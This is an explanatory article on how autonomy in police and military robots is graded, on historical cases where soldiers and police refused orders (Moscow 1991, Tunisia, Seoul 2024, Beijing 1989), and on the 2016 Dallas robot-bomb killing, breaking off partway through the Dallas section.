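# Autonomy in Police and Military Robots and the State's Power to Coerce

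## How autonomy in police and military robots is graded

Police and military robots are uncrewed machines that move, watch or use force for the police or an army. They include bomb-disposal vehicles, camera drones, armed aircraft, gun turrets and small flying munitions that crash into their targets. Many work by remote operation, in which a person at a distance controls the machine's movements and every use of force. Software has long been taking over parts of that person's work. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), the former Pentagon advisers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn cite the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr., who promised in 1916 that his light-chasing "electric dog" would lead to self-guiding boats and torpedoes. By the 1980s the United States had fielded the Patriot missile system and shipborne guns that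 detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could.

Autonomy in police and military robots matters to politics as well as war because governments have always applied force through people. State coercion is a government's use or threat of force to make people comply with its decisions. It depends on enforcers (soldiers, police officers and guards), who sometimes refuse orders. A machine that does part of their work may change how many enforcers a government needs and what the remaining ones can refuse to do. Judging how far this has gone in a given case requires a way to grade autonomy, which engineers define as a machine's ability to perform a task on its own. Several grading schemes exist, and they measure different things.

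### One robot on one patrol

*Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018), a law review article on American policing, gives the example of a patrol officer who arrives at a domestic violence call and launches a small drone from the trunk of her car. The drone sends live video to a second officer at the station house, who monitors the scene and can use whatever tools the drone carries. The drone keeps itself at the best distance from the officer on foot, and nobody at the station steers it.

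This patrol involves six functions. The drone has to move. Officers or software have to search the yard and the house and identify what the camera picks up, such as which person is the attacker and whether the object in his hand is a phone or a knife. They then have to decide whether to use force and, if so, apply it, perhaps with pepper spray, a less-lethal weapon (one meant to incapacitate or disperse people without killing them). If a second drone is covering the back door, the two drones also have to coordinate. In Sinclair's example, software does much of the moving and the officers do nearly everything else.

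Engineers can automate any of the six and leave the others to people, so a robot that moves by itself may have no autonomy over force. Some American fighter aircraft carry a system that takes control when a disoriented pilot is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot, but it plays no part in firing weapons. Sailors steer a warship, but the Phalanx gun on its deck can aim and fire by algorithm once an operator switches that mode on, as Horowitz explains in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Operators largely piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American flying munition, and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

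### Three scales

The oldest of the well-known scales has nothing to do with weapons. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 1978 in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It has ten steps:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
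3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not perform it.
5. The computer performs the action it has selected if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
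9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program determines that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

For a weapon, the changes from level 5 to level 7 matter most. At level 5 the machine needs a person's approval to act, at level 6 the person can only veto the action, and at level 7 the person has no veto. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, which matters a good deal to anyone trying to reconstruct a killing but comes too late to prevent it.

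Jai Galliott, a scholar of military ethics, proposed four levels of autonomy for unmanned systems in 2015. The lowest is teleoperation, in which a human operator controls every powered movement. Under supervisory autonomy, the operator specifies movements, positions or basic actions, and the system performs them under close watch. Under task autonomy, the operator sets a general task and the platform works out how to do it. A fully autonomous system, which for Galliott is a limiting case, would create and complete its own tasks with no human input beyond the decision to build it. These levels describe how the platform as a whole operates, so they give little information about who controls the use of force. The patrol drone ranks above teleoperation because it does some of its own flying, even though a person controls every use of force.

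Sinclair defines three levels of autonomy for police robots. A human operator steers a remotely operated robot and works its tools. A semi-autonomous robot shares the work with a human controller, with the work divided at the point where armed force is used. A fully autonomous robot acts without human input and adjusts its later reactions based on what it has encountered. Unlike the military scales, Sinclair's also distinguishes a joint patrol, in which the robot has a human partner on the scene, from an independent patrol, in which it works alone. He proposes as a rule of thumb that the more autonomous a police robot is, the less lethal it should be.

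### In, on and out of the loop

Most public argument uses simpler terms, which describe a person's role in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine uses force only after a person approves that use. With a human on the loop, the machine can use force by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine uses force by itself and nobody can stop it in time.

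Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz set out these terms in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* illustrates their middle category with an anti-missile battery, which has to fire faster than a human can react in order to work. The example exposes a weakness in the category, because the battery's supervisor can stop later shots but hardly the first one. For that shot the human is out of the loop, however the system is classified. This may be tolerable against incoming missiles, but it would be much less so for a gun pointed at a crowd, where the first shot is the main concern.

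The same machine can also change category depending on whether someone is supervising it. Scharre gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which its owner supervises while at home but which runs unsupervised once the owner goes out.

### Scharre's objection to a single scale

Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to the think tank's introduction to Scharre (2023) in *NOTEWORTHY*. He thinks that any single ladder of levels is too simple. In the passages of his book *Army of None* collected in *Notes on autonomous agents from The Army of None*, he separates three dimensions that such a ladder merges, and a machine can rise on any one of them without moving on the others. The first is the task the machine performs, since the consequences of a mistake differ between a thermostat and a nuclear launch system. The second is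 whether the human is in, on or out of the loop during that task. The third is the sophistication of the machine's decision-making. "Automatic" devices link sensing directly to action, "automated" ones weigh several inputs, and "autonomous" ones have users who know the goal but cannot predict each step.

A weapon can rate high on one dimension of autonomy and low on another. A landmine performs the gravest task, killing, with no human in the loop, since the soldier who laid it may be far away or dead when it explodes. Yet its mechanism is very simple, just a switch that sets off the charge when pressure closes it.

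A radar-homing missile is harder to classify. As Horowitz described it to Schneider, a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile, which turns on its seeker after a certain distance, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar may be on the roof of a school. The pilot's approval of the attack suggests that a human is in the loop, but the pilot cannot call the missile back. The classification depends largely on whether the launch or the impact counts as the moment of decision.

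A remotely piloted drone may have the most advanced computing of the three weapons, enough to hold its course, steady its camera and even land itself, but a person approves every shot. The drone ranks first in sophistication and the mine last, while ranking them by independence from human control over force reverses the order. A single number therefore can't express both sophistication and independence.

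The objection also applies to Sinclair's top level, "fully autonomous", which depends partly on whether the processor can learn and partly on whether a human could prevent the robot from acting. Those are separate matters. Specialists also disagree on where sophistication becomes autonomy. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a 2019 report of the International Committee of the Red Cross that found "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems". For questions about coercion, the human's relation to the machine matters most, because it determines whether a person is still in a position to refuse.

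### The American definitions and their critics

The Pentagon defines its terms in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which let operators stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Its software may find, track and prioritize targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to them, as long as the operator still chooses the targets. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a whole category, such as a model of tank.

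Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that this text revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it. The revision drops the word "human" before "operator", but its glossary still defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

The levels line up roughly as follows.

| Who controls the use of force | Loop | Sheridan and Verplank | Sinclair | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
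| A person steers the machine and fires | In | Step 1 | Remotely operated | Remotely operated platform |
| The machine does part of the work; a person approves the attack | In | Step 5 | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| The machine attacks; a person can stop it | On | Step 6 | Fully autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| The machine attacks; nobody can stop it in time | Out | Steps 7 to 10 | Fully autonomous | Autonomous |

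The weapons from the previous test fit the American column poorly. Homing missiles count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target, even though no one controls the missile in flight. Mines arguably meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive excludes them. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, but it binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to American police departments' armed robots.

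In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and critics suggested changes. Just Security called for tighter wording within the existing structure, partly because of weapons that armies use with less autonomy than the technology allows. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Such weapons are hard to classify because the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous ones by what their users intend. This matters if a government wants fewer people involved in its use of force, because where only policy keeps the human in the loop, a change of policy could remove the human without any new hardware.

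The other complaint concerns target groups. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. Just Security wrongly treats the exclusion of broad target classes as only implied, when the glossary states it explicitly. But the explicit exclusion doesn't settle the question, because the operator did select a discrete group, and that group no longer exists in the form the operator approved.

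Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, make a more ambitious proposal. In their CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that the Pentagon looks for autonomy in the drone or missile even though target selection is moving into the software that commands it. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether inside a munition or running as command software, that can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

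Horowitz and Kahn argue in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the software armies now use to recommend targets is not a weapon system, because humans decide whether to proceed. They distinguish between the decision to begin an operation, the choice of targets within it and the use of a particular weapon, and they place this software in the second stage.

The two positions are closer than they sound. If a person judges each recommendation, the software does not meet CSIS's own definition of an autonomous weapon either. Bondar and Mande blur this point by adding that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include a great many advisory programs. The difficult case is a person who approves every recommendation in a few seconds, because both definitions depend on whether a person is present, not on how much judging that person does.

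### Networks and the number of operators

Command software of this kind allows networked control, which joins many machines, sensors and operators in one system so that commanders can give orders centrally and operators can be far away. According to CSIS, Ukraine's Delta combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. A drone attached to such a network can be controlled from farther away, but it may have no more autonomy than one flown by a soldier in the next field.

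On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts meeting in Geneva agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers at least one weapon and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be integrated, and one used the phrase "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari explains that this wording excluded equipment such as a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that the new wording is looser. One sensor may spot a target, a second program may confirm it and whichever launcher is free may fire, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. The description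 also requires loss of life, which excludes a machine that only gasses or stuns people.

Operator ratio is the number of machines that one operator controls or supervises at a time, not the total number of people a machine needs. CSIS counts three to six people in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike by one small drone on one target, including a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. The pilot's operator ratio is still one. Anduril promises a much higher ratio, with teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator", but this is the company's description of its own product.

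None of the scales registers a change in this ratio. A police department might have ten patrol drones and ten pilots, each of whom approves any use of force by one drone. If it then buys software that does the flying and searching, it can keep one officer in a control room to approve force for all ten. A human is in the loop before and after, although nine of the pilots are gone. Moving the remaining officer to another city would not change the American category either, because a remotely operated platform is one whose operator is "not physically on the platform", however far away.

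In a hypothetical case, if each drone sends its operator a request to use force every five minutes and a considered answer takes 30 seconds, one officer can serve ten drones with no time left over. In general, the limit is the interval between requests divided by the time each answer takes. With twenty drones, either the requests pile up or the officer has only 15 seconds for each. Police or military managers who want more drones per officer therefore have to use them where they will make fewer requests, accept delays, or let approvals become hastier. Hastier approvals leave the system's autonomy label unchanged but reduce the human judgment that the label implies.

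### Four questions to put to any case

Because the levels leave out so much, four questions help to assess any robot that a state uses for force. Sinclair's patrol drone can serve as a test case.

*Which functions does the machine perform?* The drone follows its human partner by itself. The officers search, identify and decide.

The drone still needs two officers, one at the scene and one at the station, plus whoever maintains it and commands the shift. The operator ratio is one, because the station officer handles a single drone. If that officer took on nine more, each drone would need fewer people, but its level of autonomy would stay the same.

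*Who could refuse an order?* Refusal here means any way that enforcers withhold obedience, from open mutiny to delay and deliberate inaction. The officer at the station can refuse to use the drone's tools, and the officer at the scene can refuse to launch it. If software decided whether to use force, the station officer could no longer refuse, and anyone who objected would have to do so earlier, at the launch, in the workshop or when the programmers set the rules.

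*Who is responsible for the result?* If the station officer uses pepper spray on the wrong person, responsibility starts with that officer and passes up the chain of command. If software picks the person, there may be an accountability gap, meaning that no person can fairly or practically be held responsible for the harm. The same problem arises in an army. If the swarm breaks the law of war while chasing the scattered tanks, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

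## When soldiers and police refuse orders

Soldiers and police who refused orders have sometimes stopped a government from using force on its own population. How much each refusal contributed is harder to establish, partly because many accounts come from participants who wanted credit afterwards. Soldiers or police held back in Moscow in 1991, in Tunisia in 2011 and in Seoul in 2024, and each time the attempt to rule by force failed. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused, but his army went in without him.

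### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a committee of eight Soviet officials announced a state of emergency and removed President Mikhail Gorbachev. Its members included Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB security service, and Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the White House, the Russian parliament building in Moscow.

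Kryuchkov wanted Alpha, the KGB's special operations group, to take the White House. Its commander, Viktor Karpukhin, later said that Kryuchkov had put him in charge of 15,000 troops and told him to storm the building and seize Yeltsin. He claimed that his men could have done so in under half an hour, though many civilians would have died, and that he had avoided carrying out the order from the start. Other Alpha officers remembered him intending at first to obey, according to The Irish Times' *KGB general who refused to obey orders and arrest Yeltsin*. Yeltsin said that week that KGB chiefs had threatened about 20 Alpha commanders, one by one, with court-martial and execution, and that their refusals had delayed the attack from 6 p.m. to 3 a.m., according to Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*. But he was describing meetings held by his opponents, and he had good reason to flatter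 the men who spared him.

The army's generals behaved less heroically. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a study from the Pentagon's National Defense University, found no evidence that any of them refused Yazov's orders to bring troops into Moscow. Nobody dissented when commanders met on 20 August to plan the assault. Pavel Grachev, who led the airborne forces, testified that he thought the plan dubious but kept his opinion to himself. He and the air force chief were also negotiating privately with Yeltsin's side and promising to defy an order to attack. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), an opinion article, credits Grachev with refusing an order to arrest Yeltsin on the evening of 19 August. That is hard to reconcile with his silence at the planning meeting the next day. The article also concludes that he mainly wanted to be on the winning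 side.

Crowds did much to stop the troops. Thousands of people surrounded the White House, and some sat on the hatches of armoured vehicles to keep the paratroopers inside from getting out quickly. The first tanks had no ammunition. The plotters had at most 20,000 men in the city and no effective unified command, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995*, whose author reported from inside the building. On the night of 20 August, Yazov heard how large the crowds were and ordered the troops to halt. The National Defense University study attributes his decision to the prospect of major bloodshed, since only a few troops had gone over to Yeltsin.

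Alpha's reluctance mattered because the plan needed a trained assault team, and the crowd made the assault much harder to order. But in October 1993 paratroopers and Alpha carried out a similar plan against the same building, this time for Yeltsin.

### Tunisia, January 2011

In the familiar account of the Tunisian revolution, the hero is General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff. Signé and Smida, in *Actions of the Tunisian Army in Gafsa in 2008*, state as fact that he refused President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's order to shoot protesters on 12 January 2011. Ben Ali fled two days later.

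Ammar himself testified that April that he had never received such an order, and he called the story "a false rumor". The blogger Yassine Ayari later wrote that he had invented the story to destabilize the government. New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution*, drawn from research by the political scientist Sharan Grewal, reports that Ben Ali used the police and the National Guard against the protests and kept the army in its barracks until 8 January. He then ordered the army to protect police stations, party offices and other sites. Ammar obeyed, which freed more police to confront the crowds.

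The soldiers at those sites were less obedient than their general. When protesters attacked the buildings, the troops typically looked away, and some tried to shield protesters from the police. openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* calls this shirking, as distinct from outright disobedience and from full defection, in which a whole institution turns against the ruler. Shirking made the rumour about Ammar more believable, and it spread to the police, who began to doubt that the army would support them. On the evening of 13 January, some police and guardsmen handed in their weapons at army barracks.

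The open mutiny came the next afternoon. Colonel Samir Tarhouni of the police Anti-Terrorism Brigade went to the airport with 11 men and captured 28 of Ben Ali's in-laws, who were trying to leave the country. Within hours he had about 170 men. The head of the presidential guard told Ben Ali that he could no longer guarantee his safety, and the president flew out at 5:47 p.m., expecting to return. Some Tunisian conscripts and police officers did refuse orders, but they did so after weeks of protest, and their refusal had the effect it did partly because people believed a false story about another refusal.

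### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea offers the best documented case of slow compliance. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he lift it. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, names officers who delayed or withheld part of what their superiors wanted:

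| Officer | Order or request | What the officer did |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Let army helicopters cross Seoul's airspace | Refused three times because nobody would state the purpose clearly |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Bring lawmakers out of the Assembly | Told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na | Support a seizure of the election commission's servers | Objected on legal grounds, with six colleagues |
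| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young | Help set up a joint command post with the police | Reported that the order was illegal; her corps sent no troops |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Send police to the Assembly and arrest lawmakers | Sent the police but did not make the arrests |

Kim's refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, and they reached the Assembly at 23:40. At 01:02, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers had 82 minutes to stop the vote, and would have had about two hours without the delay. They did not stop it, partly because they avoided violence and partly because civilians stood in their way. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, had broadcast himself rushing to the building and called on people to defend it. In 1980, by contrast, South Korean commandos killed more than 200 pro-democracy demonstrators in the city of Gwangju (The Washington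 Times, 2024).

Won's account is a tribute, but GIGA (2025), a German research institute, gave a less flattering one. It found that significant parts of the deployed force complied with unlawful orders, and it suggested that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. Troops took over the election commission's buildings. Counterintelligence soldiers went on that mission, although an opposition lawmaker's press release, reported by The Korea Times (2024), described them as passive throughout. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). Despite the police chief Cho Ji-ho's partial refusal, the court also convicted him of a key role in the insurrection, including the blockade of the Assembly.

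### Beijing in 1989 and Myanmar in 2021

On 18 May 1989, superiors told Major General Xu Qinxian to send 15,000 men of his 38th Group Army into Beijing with weapons and armoured vehicles. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square, and the Communist Party leadership had decided to impose martial law. A recording of Xu's secret trial appeared online in late 2025, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) provides an English transcript. Xu told the judges that he had objected because the protests were a mass political movement in which "good people and bad people" were mixed. He had proposed relying on the police and keeping the army in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him.

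His refusal had narrow limits. He telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, and at trial he explained that the unit should carry it out even though he was unwilling to take part himself. Torigian (2026) adds in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that fellow officers persuaded Xu to lead the troops after all the next day, not knowing that the leadership had already removed him from command. The 38th Group Army set out without him. Residents blocked its first attempt to enter the city centre on 20 May, but the leadership had many more units and two weeks to try again. On 3 and 4 June soldiers fired on protesters and bystanders, killing hundreds of people and by some estimates thousands, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. Xu received a five-year prison sentence.

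Xu commanded far more men than any of the colonels in Seoul, yet his refusal achieved less because his superiors could replace him in a day and he did nothing to delay the order. Colonel Kim had no troops at the Assembly, but the helicopters needed his approval, and the operation had no time to spare.

Myanmar is a more recent case of forces that obeyed. After the army seized power in February 2021, soldiers and police fired on protesters in many cities, and on 27 March alone they killed more than 100 people. Some individuals refused. Tha Peng, a police lance corporal, told Reuters that he had twice declined to shoot at protesters before resigning and fleeing to India, and other officers also crossed the border. They left one at a time, and their units continued to follow orders.

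### The statistical evidence

Selected cases cannot show how often refusal decides the outcome. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to measure this in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They reported that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when there were defections by the security forces.

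The 46-fold ratio makes sense only as a comparison of odds. If it compared probabilities, campaigns without defections could succeed at most about 2 percent of the time. With defections, a campaign that otherwise had a 25 percent chance of success (odds of 1 to 3) would have a chance of about 94 percent (odds of 46 to 3). This is a very large difference, but part of it may come from soldiers abandoning governments that were about to fall anyway.

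A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 campaigns face crumbling governments and 100 face solid ones. Protesters win 90 percent of the time against the crumbling governments and 10 percent of the time against the solid ones, whatever the soldiers do. Soldiers defect from 80 of the crumbling governments and 10 of the solid ones. Across all 200 campaigns, protesters win 73 of the 90 with defections and 27 of the 110 without. The odds of success are about 13 times as high with defections, even though defections have no effect in this example.

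Real soldiers behave partly in this way. The Soviet commander in Leningrad announced the state of emergency on television, then turned neutral once the coup was visibly failing. Sharon Nepstad, a sociologist who compared Egypt, Bahrain and Syria in 2011, found that soldiers' choices depended on the benefits they received from the government and on whether they expected it to survive. In an earlier comparison of three successful and three failed nonviolent uprisings, she had found that defections were a critical difference between the two groups. Six cases also can't show whether defections cause a government's fall or are a symptom of it, but researchers can check the order of events. In Tunisia defection was both, since the protests made the police waver and the police mutiny then prompted the president to flee.

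The evidence supports the moderate conclusion that defection by a large part of the security forces often brings down an already weak government. It does not show that the factor of 46 is the effect of persuading soldiers to refuse orders. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third had succeeded since 2010.

### The guardianship dilemma

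Open refusal is rare, but the possibility of it constantly affects how rulers treat their forces. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to bargain with him or remove him, an underlying problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In Timothy Besley and James Robinson's 2010 model, a government can pay soldiers enough to make a coup unattractive, accept the risk of one, or keep the army too weak to attempt it.

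Suppose a ruler collects 100 units of revenue a year and expects an uprising. He has a 60 percent chance of surviving it with a small army and a 90 percent chance with a large one. A coup would have a 10 percent chance of success with the small army and a 50 percent chance with the large one. Officers who succeed take all 100 units, and those who fail get nothing. To keep the officers loyal, the ruler has to promise them at least what a coup is worth on average.

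| | Small army | Large army |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving the uprising | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that a coup succeeds | 10% | 50% |
| Pay needed for loyalty | 10 | 50 |
| Left for the ruler if he survives | 90 | 50 |
| What the ruler can expect to keep | 54 | 45 |

The ruler does better with the small army, even though it leaves him four times as likely to lose to the crowd. If the large army could not threaten him, he could expect to keep 90 before paying for its upkeep. This is why some writers fear that robots would free rulers from having to choose between protection from the crowd and safety from their own army.

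Tunisia's rulers made a similar choice. Habib Bourguiba, the first president, spent heavily on education and social services and little on the army. He put the National Guard under the Interior Ministry to keep it from conspiring with the army, and he promoted loyal officers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). His successor, Ben Ali, continued to neglect the army and was reluctant even to let it out to train. When his police gave way in 2011, he had to turn to soldiers who owed him little.

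In a 2013 article on military intervention in dictatorships, Milan Svolik argued that the likelihood of intervention depends partly on the size of the threat from the population. A ruler who faces little unrest can do without a powerful army, while one who faces constant mass opposition has to concede so much to the army that it gets its way without a coup. Svolik expects open interventions mostly at intermediate levels of threat, where the ruler and the army may each misjudge how far they can push the other.

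Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev disputed the logic of the dilemma in 2015, pointing out that officers who overthrow a ruler must then defeat the enemy he hired them to fight. In the example, if a large army that seized power had a 90 percent chance of defeating the uprising, a coup would be worth 45 rather than 50. If the crowd were strong enough to make the odds even, a coup would be worth only 25, so loyalty would become cheaper as the danger grew. They argue that the risk comes mainly from rulers and officers holding different beliefs about how serious the threat is. This weakens the claim that strong armies are always dangerous to their rulers, but the ruler still has to pay for loyalty.

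### What refusal depends on

Soldiers find it harder to shoot people they regard as their own. Karpukhin said of the Moscow crowd that "these were absolutely ordinary people". Tunisia's conscripts came from the same population as the protesters and had no training in repression. Bahrain's rulers, a Sunni family governing a mostly Shia population, recruited their forces largely from Sunnis, many of them foreigners. In 2011 the army stayed united and used force for them. Background is only one influence, however. Silverman, in *The Arab Military in the Arab Spring*, compared Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria and rejected explanations that rely on a single cause. He examined ethnic favouritism alongside patronage, the government's perceived legitimacy and its tactical control of the troops.

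Being present also matters, because a soldier in front of a crowd can see whom he is about to hurt, and the crowd can talk to him or climb onto his vehicle. But Colonel Kim stopped the helicopters without facing a crowd, and the legal officers worked from documents. They were able to refuse because the operation had to go through them and they knew enough to ask what it was for.

Fear of punishment can lead soldiers to obey or to refuse. Alpha's officers reportedly faced threats of execution for refusing, and Xu went to prison. But Soviet commanders had also learned that obeying could ruin them. After troops broke up a peaceful demonstration in Tbilisi in 1989, political leaders let the general in charge take the blame. Grachev's deputy, Alexander Lebed, later complained that orders to use soldiers against civilians had come only by telephone. The 1991 plotters also avoided written orders,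 and according to The Moscow Times' 2011 article, this made officers suspect they would be blamed again. South Korea is now considering formal protection for soldiers who refuse. Hwang (2026), in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*, reports that the defence ministry is reviewing ways to let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and, in certain cases, refuse them.

Most of all, an officer has to guess what other officers will do. One who refuses alone faces a court-martial, but a government can hardly try half its army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh applied this idea to coups, arguing that officers tend to join the side they expect their colleagues to join, even if they dislike that side. According to a War on the Rocks summary of his argument, the Soviet coup plotters had far more power than Yeltsin's supporters in 1991 but lost the contest over information.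 Yeltsin's staff telephoned military friends to say that part of a motor rifle division had changed sides, when they had only persuaded one major to move six unarmed tanks.

A small change in expectations can therefore have a large effect, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 with a model of riots. The same reasoning applies to refusal. If one of ten officers will refuse whatever happens, another will refuse once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to nine, all ten end up refusing. But if the officer who needed one example now needs two, only the first officer refuses. The false story about Ammar worked because it seemed to supply the missing examples.

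### Refusing lawful orders and taking power

Enforcers can also refuse to obey courts and elected governments. After the National Assembly impeached Yoon, investigators came to arrest him with a judge's warrant, but his Presidential Security Service blocked them. Hundreds of its agents guarded his residence, and investigators did not take him into custody until 15 January 2025, about two weeks after the court issued the warrant. The guards' loyalty to one man delayed enforcement of the law, much as the colonels' doubts had delayed martial law. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon, partly for using the guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

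In 2011 Egypt's army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak, and many observers praised it for siding with the people. Holmes and Koehler, two scholars of the uprisings, reject this portrait of the army as a champion of democracy and argue that it gives foreign governments a convenient pretext for supporting the army. By February 2013 senior officers were privately asking opposition groups whether they would approve of the army removing the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. The army removed him that July. On 14 August security forces broke up a protest camp of his supporters in Cairo's Rabaa Square, where Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 dead.

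## Police robots that kill by remote control: Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016 police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remotely operated robot. Police1's *Timeline* calls it the first known killing of its kind in the United States. Six years later San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors voted to let its police use robots for deadly force, then reversed the decision within days. Neither city's robots could decide to use force, but both cases raise a problem about the people who do, because American law on deadly force developed around officers who stood close to the person they killed and often had only seconds to think.

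### The Dallas standoff

On the evening of 7 July, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran, opened fire on officers policing a protest march in downtown Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians. Police followed him to the second floor of El Centro College, where he took cover in an alcove behind a brick corner. According to *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (Wanebo, 2018), officers had no line of sight to him and would have had to cross about thirty feet of open hallway to reach him from the far stairwell.

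The standoff lasted more than four hours. Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked to Johnson through most of it, and the two sides exchanged fire several times. Johnson asked how many officers he had killed and claimed to have planted bombs. In Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*, Gordon recalls offering him a chance to speak to television crews, but Johnson answered that the time for talking was over.

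Accounts of how the plan began differ. Police chief David Brown said he had asked for a creative way to end the standoff and that his officers "improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes", according to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016). Thompson (2020), in *Standoff*, traces the idea to Jeremy Borchardt, a SWAT officer who specialized in getting through doors and walls with explosives, and says he rejected several others first. Tear gas might have brought Johnson out shooting, and many officers had no gas masks. Firing heavy rifles through the wall would have been guesswork, and students might still have been in the building. The team's robot could carry a shotgun, but it moved so slowly that Johnson would probably have disabled it, while a bomb only had to get close to him.

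Borchardt took the idea to his sergeant, Josh Hertel, who at first refused. The team normally used a few grams of explosive, and Borchardt wanted a pound. Hertel feared that the blast wave would injure officers in the confined space, and that Johnson might escape if they pulled back far enough to be safe. Borchardt replied that their orders already let them use any available weapon once deadly force was justified, and that any officer sent down the hallway would die. Hertel then agreed and told the team to start building, though commanders still had to approve the plan.

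According to Wanebo's chronology, Brown heard the plan at about 12:45 a.m. and decided on the way to a hospital to meet the families of dead officers. He gave little guidance on the explosive beyond "Don't bring the building down", according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*. Borchardt then drove the robot down the hallway by remote control while Gordon kept Johnson talking. iNFOnews reported that SWAT members later said they had told Johnson the robot was bringing him a phone. Johnson shot at the robot, without effect. At about 1:28 a.m. police detonated the bomb and killed him.

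### Who decided, and who reviewed the decision

The department had bought the robot in 2008 for bomb disposal. It weighed 790 pounds and had an arm that could grip and lift. Officers identified Johnson, decided to kill him and chose the weapon. Borchardt then drove the robot, and officers set off the charge. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this is step 1, where the person does the whole job. Wanebo declines to call the machine a robot and treats it as an extension of the officer at the controls.

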